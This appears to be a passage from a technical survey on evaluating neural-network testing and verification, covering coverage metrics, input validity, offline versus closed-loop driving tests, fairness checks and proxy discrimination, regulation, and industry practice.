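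In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tried a search that pursued coverage and violations at the same time. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), the experiment added a term to the PGD attack that rewarded higher neuron coverage, and the attack became worse at producing adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues add that pursuing coverage could make the inputs less natural, and that coverage sometimes correlated negatively with fault detection.

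Yang and colleagues ran a more direct comparison. They used DeepHunter, a tool that alters images, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and collected the altered images that a network misclassified. Some of these raised coverage and some did not. The team retrained networks on one kind or the other and found no significant difference on any of 11 quality measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Gradient attacks also produced misclassified images at a significantly higher rate than DeepHunter did.

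In DeepHunter's favour, however, training a network against gradient attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and it lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images. The two methods therefore find partly different faults. But DeepHunter also uses a different set of alterations, so the experiment does not show that coverage explains the difference.

### Counting faults in natural images

Most early evaluations of coverage used adversarial examples as the faults. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used ordinary images instead. To avoid counting near-identical mistakes as separate faults, they grouped misclassified images by content and type of misclassification, and counted each group as one fault.

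They checked the grouping by retraining. After training on 85% of the images in one group, a 12-layer network classified 67% of that group's remaining images correctly, but only 28% of the images in other groups. The groups therefore seem to reflect different weaknesses, though they are not perfectly separate.

For six combinations of network and dataset, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. Comparing sets of equal size matters, because a bigger set tends to have both more coverage and more faults. In each of these 30 settings, they calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of faults:

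| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, by likelihood | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, by distance | 0 of 30 |

The seven coverage measures together had 18 significant positive correlations out of 210. Chance alone would produce about five.

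Geometric diversity does not depend on the tested network. It describes each image by features from a separate, pre-trained network and measures the volume these features span, which is larger when the images are less alike. The correlations behind its perfect record are modest. For the four networks whose figures are easiest to compare, they run from 0.25 to 0.39, so diversity explains at most about 15% of the variation in the ranking of test sets.

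The gap between diversity and coverage may also be narrower than it appears in the table. With 60 test sets, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the study would usually miss a weaker one. On the 12-layer network, top-k coverage had correlations of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.27 at three of the five sizes, about the same as diversity. But its correlation fell to almost zero at the largest size, and a tester needs a measure that works consistently.

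The studies by Dong, Yang, Aghababaeyan and their colleagues all used image classifiers, and none counted discriminatory instances. Guo and colleagues include fairness among the objectives of testing and list the relationship between structural coverage and such objectives as an open problem. For fairness, the link is probably weak, because structural coverage mostly records what the network does with one input at a time, while discrimination is a difference in how it treats two inputs. For example, the tests (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) reach full neuron coverage without changing the protected attribute. Measuring coverage on the dual network would at least make the tester run both members of each pair.

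### Finer criteria, input space and planted faults

These studies may have tested coverage criteria that were too crude. Dong and colleagues suggest this, since a few inputs are often enough for high neuron coverage. Finer divisions alone don't seem to solve the problem, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used 1,000 sections per neuron and still found a significant correlation in only 5 of 30 settings. MC/DC is more promising in principle, but their results don't show how useful it is. They left it out because the sign-sign measure gave different results from the original paper on one network and crashed on the others.

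Another response is to measure coverage of the inputs instead of the neurons. Kim and colleagues report that input distribution coverage correlates strongly with fault detection, and the success of geometric diversity also supports this approach. Both measures depend on a separate network to determine how inputs differ. If that network doesn't capture a feature that affects the tested network, varying that feature won't raise either score.

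Mutation testing directly measures how sensitive tests are to faults, rather than how much of the network they cover. A developer makes many altered copies of a network, called mutants. The mutation score is the fraction of them that the tests distinguish from the original.

Removing the second hidden neuron from the example network's output formula gives a simple mutant, y = 1 − 0.1·h1. On the tests (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the mutant outputs 0.6 and 1. Both are positive decisions, as in the original, so these tests do not catch the mutant even though they achieve full neuron coverage. The test (6, 0) does catch it, because the original outputs −0.2 and the mutant 0.4. Here the mutation score reveals a weakness in the test set that neuron coverage does not.

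Kim and colleagues used this method to check an assumption behind NLC. Yuan and colleagues had treated a set of slightly perturbed images, none of which changed the network's prediction, as weaker than the original test set. Of 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 network, the original images detected 44 and the perturbed images 46. The difference is too small to show that the perturbed set is better, but it casts doubt on ranking that set as clearly worse.

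The usefulness of a mutation score depends on whether the planted faults resemble those developers make. Kim and colleagues would prefer to evaluate coverage criteria on real faults, but note that no comprehensive collection of them exists yet.

The measures have also been hard to compare because each came with its own code, some of which no longer runs. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that runs them with a single command. It covers neuron coverage and its variants, surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage, mutation scores and boundary coverage, which measures how well the tests explore the areas near a network's decision boundaries. The toolkit saves intermediate results, such as recorded neuron ranges and generated mutants, so that a second run is faster. The paper does not rank the measures, but someone could now repeat the study by Aghababaeyan and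 colleagues with mutation scores and input distribution coverage included.

### Fairify's decided share

Unlike structural coverage, the decided share counts answers about whole regions, including the inputs that nobody ever tests.

Biswas and Rajan report this share for each of the 25 networks on which they ran Fairify. In 30 minutes, the share reached 100% for three networks but only 0.14% for the census network AC1, or about 22 of its 16,000 regions. Fairify still found a violation there, which is enough to show that AC1 is not fair, whatever the other regions contain.

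Such a small share would be useless for certifying fairness, which requires UNSAT from every region. Even if all 22 decided regions had been UNSAT, up to 13% of all regions, or about 2,000, could still contain violations at 95% confidence. This bound treats the 22 as a random sample, which is roughly right because Fairify shuffles its regions. It may be too low, however, because the sample excludes every region on which the solver ran out of time. At the same pace, Fairify would need about 15 days to cover the whole input space. Even if it decided 99.9% of the regions, there could still be violations in the remaining 16.

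A high decided share also doesn't indicate that a network is fair, because SAT and UNSAT answers both count towards it. All three networks that reached 100% had violations, since Fairify would otherwise have certified them. For the credit network GC4, one of the three, a developer would learn much more from "no violations in 99% of regions and at least one in each of the rest" than from "100% decided", although 99% of regions may not contain 99% of applicants.

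## Whether the violations found match failures in deployment

A violation shows how a network behaves on an input, but it leads to a failure in deployment only if such an input can occur and the system around the network passes the mistake on. For fairness violations, the property being checked must also match what people mean by discrimination. Researchers have tested these conditions separately, mostly on image and driving networks.

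### Whether the inputs could occur

Test generators usually change an input slightly and assume that its correct label stays the same. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked this assumption by showing generated images to 220 people. The images came from five tools and were meant to show the digit 5, either handwritten or on a house-number plate, but a network had labelled them as something else. Two people assessed each image and either named the digit or said there was none. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both people saw a digit, and excluded images on which the two disagreed.

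| Tool | What it alters | Handwriting: valid | Handwriting: still a 5 | House numbers: valid | House numbers: still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | The compressed form of an image in a generative model | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
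| DeepJanus | The curves that outline the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The "still a 5" columns, which give shares of the valid images, are more worrying than the validity figures. If a tool changes a 5 into an image that people read as a 1, a network that classifies it as a 1 is correct, and the reported violation is a false alarm. Multiplying the last two columns gives the approximate share of house-number images that exposed genuine errors. This share ranges from 61% for DeepXplore to 5% for DeepJanus and averages about a third.

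Some of this is due to the photographs, which are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits. DLFuzz makes only slight changes, and 99% of its images of clean handwriting kept their label. So the assumption is reasonable for small perturbations of clear images, which most robustness benchmarks cover.

A valid image can still be very unlikely to occur in deployment. Riccio and Tonella point out that pixel-level changes of this kind hardly ever arise in the field unless a camera malfunctions, and consider them more relevant to security testing than to ordinary functional testing. A network that nobody has a reason to attack may never receive the adversarial examples found for it.

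Generative models are one way to get more natural inputs. They learn what the training images have in common, so a tool can change a short list of values inside the model, which then generates the image. The table shows a drawback of this approach. Sinvad's house numbers looked real to most people, but the model had usually generated a different number.

Another approach is to generate images without restriction and then filter out the invalid ones. Both filters in the experiment use a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image and rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the filters treat an image with a large rebuilding error as invalid. The filters' decisions matched people's judgments 78% of the time, and the mistakes included both rejecting valid images and accepting invalid ones. The filters rejected about two-thirds of DeepXplore's handwritten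 digits, most of which people could read, apparently because the background was no longer black. They accepted all the large photographs, including those from Sinvad. Both people agreed on ten of the Sinvad images, and they saw no real object in four of those. Filters of this kind measure how similar an image is to the training data, which is related to validity but not the same.

A tester can write down many of the rules that realistic records about people follow. For example, a rule that ages are whole numbers would have excluded the fractional age code in SOCRATES's result. But rules for single attributes don't exclude impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A row of 13 codes is also much harder to judge by eye than a picture of a digit.

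Even an improbable record can prove that the protected attribute affects the network's decision for some inputs. A developer can then make the same change to real records to find out whether anyone is affected. This check takes very little work, and it addresses the objection that such records are unrealistic better than filtering them out would.

### Whether small-perturbation robustness predicts natural robustness

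Fog, dusk and a new camera usually change an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does, but these changes are not optimised to make the network fail. It is therefore an open question whether a network that is robust to small worst-case changes is also robust to large natural ones.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares networks' effective robustness on naturally different datasets with their robustness to two kinds of artificial change, adversarial attacks and corruptions such as added noise or blur. Effective robustness is how much more accurate a network is on new images than its ordinary test accuracy predicts. The eight correlations run from −0.26 to 0.61. The four for adversarial attacks run from −0.26 to 0.36, so robustness to attacks accounts for at most about 13% of the variation in effective robustness.

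The one exception was among networks trained on adversarial examples, where robustness to attacks was associated with more consistent answers on natural images that differ only slightly from each other. This is to be expected, since such images are the closest natural counterpart to a small perturbation.

Ordinary accuracy is often a better guide to performance in deployment than adversarial robustness is. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that for several natural shifts, networks' accuracy on the new data follows a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on the old. Adversarial robustness doesn't follow such a line, because networks trained in the usual way have little or none, however accurate they are. The paper also gives examples of natural shifts with no linear trend, so a developer can't assume one for a shift that nobody has measured.

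Later results are more favourable to adversarial testing. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) tests 6,466 network designs, all trained on adversarial examples, on small photographs corrupted in 15 ways. Designs that resisted attacks better also tended to do better on every type of corruption except changes in contrast. But the study compares designs within a single training method, and the corruptions are computer-generated.

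*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using both artificial corruptions and photographs taken in bad conditions. The networks' average results on the two were strongly correlated. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for each corruption separately. Performance under artificial snow predicted performance in real bad conditions well, while performance under artificial fog and changes in brightness predicted it only weakly. It therefore seems safer to rely on an average over many corruptions than on the single one that looks most like the weather in question.

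It is tempting to join these findings into a chain: resistance to attacks goes with resistance to artificial corruptions, which goes with resistance to real weather. But correlations don't carry over in this way. If A and B have a correlation of 0.7, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from

0.7 × 0.7 − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02

to

0.7 × 0.7 + (1 − 0.7²) = 1

The two parts of the evidence also come from different networks doing different tasks. To connect them, someone would have to measure how the same networks perform under attack and in real weather. The 2020 study did something similar, and the link it found was weak.

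A change in population is a different kind of shift, and it matters most for fairness. In the version of the example network where x1 can only be 2 or 4.5, the decision depends on x1 only when x2 is above 11/12 or below −11/12. Suppose that applicants in one town have values of x2 spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. None of them is a discriminatory instance. If applicants in another town have values spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, about 83% of them are. FairQuant's percentages would be the same in both towns because the network is the same. Only a proof that there is no violation anywhere in the permitted range would hold for both populations.

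### Whether a fault in the network becomes a fault in the system

When a network steers a car, each image it receives depends on its earlier steering. Developers can test the network offline, on recorded or generated images with known correct answers, or in a closed loop, where its output steers a simulated car and the simulator renders the next image from the car's new position. The tools in the earlier sections mostly test networks offline.

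In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) ran offline and closed-loop tests on three publicly available steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The two limits are meant to correspond. At 30 km/h a car covers 22.5 metres in the 2.7 seconds allowed for a driver to react, and over that distance a course 2.5° off takes it about a metre to the side.

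| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed in the loop | Failed both | Failed offline, passed in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 36 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 23 | 1 |

The tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of scenarios, nearly always because the offline test was too optimistic. In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1° on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre. If nothing corrects it, a course that is 1° off moves a car 1.5 metres sideways after 86 metres, which takes about ten seconds at 30 km/h. A verifier could have correctly proved that the error on those recorded images stays below 1°, but the proof would not have ensured that the car stayed near the centre.

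The networks that Ul Haq and colleagues tested drove so badly that 83% of all 270 runs ended in a safety violation. They stress that the rate was much higher, 74 of 76 (97%), among runs that failed the offline test with large errors. But it was still 77% among runs that passed. A developer could therefore learn rather little from either offline result, at least for networks of this quality.

They also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, under which the offline test would be enough. This took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No condition predicted agreement between the two tests more than 71% of the time, and the conditions differed from one network to the next.

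To check how well their simulator represented real roads, Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated drives with stretches of real video that required similar steering. Autumn's average errors on the simulated and real images differed by no more than 2.5° in 96% of the 92 pairs. The figure was 97% for Komanda but only 66% for Chauffeur, which did worse on simulated images. The real video showed only sunny weather, while the closed-loop scenarios also included rain and snow, so the check doesn't cover all of them.

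The link between the two levels is also poor in other networks. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites earlier studies in which a driving network's average prediction error was a bad estimate of its performance in the field, and concludes that testing the network alone is ineffective for vehicles in production.

Other parts of a system can also compensate for a network's mistakes. In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) applied the concolic tester DeepConcolic to a system that tracks a vehicle in aerial video. Neural networks detect vehicles in each frame, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion, predicts the tracked vehicle's next position. DeepConcolic altered up to four frames in a row so that the networks missed the vehicle.

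Some of these attacks sent the tracker off course. In others it drifted for a while, then returned to the right vehicle, because the filter kept predicting a position while the detections were missing. The damage was also hard to predict. On one track, altering frames 9 and 10 led the tracker further astray than altering frames 9, 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues illustrate these effects with individual tracks and don't say how common each is, so a developer can't tell from this experiment how reliably the tracker recovers.

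In many self-driving systems, one network predicts how other road users will move and a separate planner chooses the car's path. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, combined several predictors with two planners in 50 difficult traffic scenes. The simple planner considers only the most likely prediction, while the other prepares for several. Here the prediction error is the average distance in metres between the true path and the best of six guesses:

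| Predictor | Prediction error | Collisions, simple planner | Collisions, planner with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 10% | 4% |
| MTR | 0.60 | 12% | 8% |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 14% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 16% | 2% |

MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters than MTR, was only fifth in accuracy but had the best overall driving score among the real predictors. This ranking is fragile, because one collision in 50 scenes is 2%, and the gap between MTR-Mini and MTR comes down to three collisions. The effect of the planner is much clearer. Over all eight predictors tested, the simple planner had 55 collisions in 400 runs and the other had 19. Even with perfect knowledge of where everyone would go, the simple planner collided in six scenes, so no improvement to the prediction network would have prevented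 those crashes. (The other road users replayed recorded movements and could not react to the car, which may have caused some of them.)

Closed-loop scores are still not sufficient on their own. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines the internal signals of driving networks that score well in simulation. In near-collisions, these networks often failed to predict in time where the surrounding vehicles would go. A good score can thus come from behaviour that works in ordinary traffic, and testing the network itself can expose a weakness that the score does not show.

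Verifiers can include the feedback loop between a network and its surroundings when the surroundings are simple enough to write as equations. The drone-stability benchmark in the yearly competition does this for a controller with six inputs. No comparable equations exist for a camera in a city street, so the loop for driving networks still has to be tested in simulation and on the road.

### Whether individual fairness captures discrimination

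The weakest part of fairness checking is the property itself. A network that ignores the protected attribute always passes the strict check, but it can still discriminate through other attributes that act as substitutes, which is known as proxy discrimination. Huang and colleagues made networks of this kind by setting the protected attribute's weights to zero.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Most of group A live in the north of a city and most of group B in the south. In every part of the table, 80% of applicants would repay a loan. In the past, the lender's staff turned down people from the south. A network trained on their decisions has learned to approve every applicant with a northern postcode and nobody else:

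| Postcode | Group | Applicants | Would repay | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | 400 | 320 | 400 |
| North | B | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| South | A | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| South | B | 400 | 320 | 0 |

The network approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap is just as large among people who would repay, with loans going to 320 of 400 in group A but only 80 of 400 in group B. Postcode doesn't predict repayment here, so the lender can't defend the rule as a measure of risk. Yet changing only an applicant's group never changes the decision, so THEMIS, ADF, Fairify and PyFair would all find no violations, and a proof of strict individual fairness would be correct.

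Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which Huang and colleagues mention among the examples that motivate fairness testing, shows the same mechanism. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned from past applications to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a club. A test that changed only an applicant's recorded sex would have left that word in the CV.

Looser properties can catch a proxy if the tester specifies it. A query that ignored differences in postcode, as one of Biswas and Rajan's did for marital status, would compare a northerner from group A with a southerner from group B and report a violation. It would also report violations for any other network in which postcode affects a decision, including one that uses postcode to price flood risk. Solvers cannot help decide which uses of an attribute are legitimate, so the tester has to do this beforehand.

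CausalFT, the add-on by Du and Chen, chooses the proxy from the data, and in this example it would pick the postcode. Varying the proxy within a pair, which seemed like a flaw under the strict definition, is useful here because it can expose discrimination through that proxy. But CausalFT picks only one attribute, so it could miss a network that infers someone's group from several weaker proxies.

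The strict check also has a good case behind it. It produces two records that differ only in a protected attribute that should not matter, and anyone can run them through the network. The developer doesn't need to settle how similar two people are, or whether a gap in approval rates reflects income, past discrimination or something else. After a repair, the developer can reuse the pair as a regression test. The check is not trivial to pass when the protected attribute is among the inputs, since FairQuant found violations in all 32 networks its creators tested.

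The two positions are compatible because failing a check is strong evidence of a fault that the developer can fix, while passing rules out only one way of discriminating. A network that never receives the protected attribute cannot discriminate in that way, so it will always pass.

### What courts and regulators examine

US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, where someone is treated worse because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule harms one group more without sufficient justification. EU law similarly separates direct from indirect discrimination. A discriminatory instance is evidence about disparate treatment, while the postcode example is a case of disparate impact.

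Evidence of disparate impact usually begins with a comparison of selection rates between groups. US federal guidelines on hiring, issued in 1978, generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. If the postcode network selected job applicants, its ratio would be 20/80, or one quarter. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit that reports such ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the tools that search for discriminatory instances don't compute them.

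In credit, the strict check often has no protected attribute to change, because US lenders may not consider race or sex when they assess an applicant and may consider age only within limits. A network that obeys this rule doesn't have race or sex as an input, unlike most of the census and credit networks in the experiments. The remaining dispute is about proxies and group differences, and federal policy has moved away from both. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but it did not repeal the statute that lets job applicants sue over disparate impact.

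The best-known hiring case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was turned down every time. In July 2024 the judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead, reasoning that a software company can be liable as an agent of the employers who use it. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. A certificate of strict individual fairness would not show whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants, which is the central question in the age claim.

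The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also make the systems suitably robust, including against attacks such as adversarial examples. The act doesn't set a value of ε or a minimum coverage, and it doesn't require a proof, so providers may use tools that combine verification and testing but don't have to. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

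Aviation regulators have gone furthest towards accepting proofs. Certification standards for conventional aircraft software already recognise formal methods as a source of evidence. In a 2023 report, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how these methods could support the approval of a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part. The agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, written for early applicants, also discusses using formal methods to gather evidence of robustness. Approval would still depend on evidence about the whole system.

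Sun and colleagues also draw a link to certification, since standards for aircraft and car software recommend MC/DC coverage and DeepConcolic applies a version of it to neural networks. However, the standards' recommendation doesn't by itself justify relying on the version for networks, because structural coverage and faults are only weakly correlated.

### Use in industry and faults in products

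For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists at nine companies in six countries about how they test self-driving systems. The companies run scenarios in simulation, then add tests with real hardware, on test tracks and on public roads. They count collisions, driver interventions and the share of planned scenarios covered, and some set mileage targets for each stage of a release. The practices the specialists described don't include formal verification of networks.

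Their complaints match several of the research findings. One interviewee said that scenarios produced by optimisation or AI can be unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving. Another said that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer, the same problem that arises with quantised weights. Some critical failures occur once and then can't be reproduced, and the interviewees knew of no general remedy.

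In Song and colleagues' study, the hardest question was when to stop testing. Companies combine requirements, measurements and comparisons with human drivers, and where the boundary is unclear, some rely partly on their engineers' experience. Nobody had a generally accepted way to decide that a system is safe enough. A verifier can't decide this by itself, because proving that no pixel change below some ε alters a label answers a much narrower question. The researchers recruited seven of the nine participants through existing contacts, so other companies may work differently.

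Another obstacle is that industrial developers of neural networks find testing metrics and tools hard to use, partly because few fit into their companies' existing systems, according to recent interviews cited by Kao and colleagues.

Few published cases show a tool of this kind finding a fault in a deployed product. There is no sign that any of the 25 networks used to compare Fairify and PyCT was ever used to make real loan decisions. The closest example for fairness is Chaudhary and colleagues' test of commercial language models. GPT-4 and Gemini were in public use, and some of their answers differed by demographic group, but mostly after a jailbreak that ordinary users would not type.

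The evidence is clearer for robustness. In 2019, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that they had switched on a Tesla's automatic wipers in dry conditions using adversarial images. They also reported that small stickers on the road misled its lane-keeping system, so that the car steered towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern, because a driver can take over at any time. The search had found inputs that worked on a real car, but the researchers and Tesla disagreed about whether they amounted to a failure.
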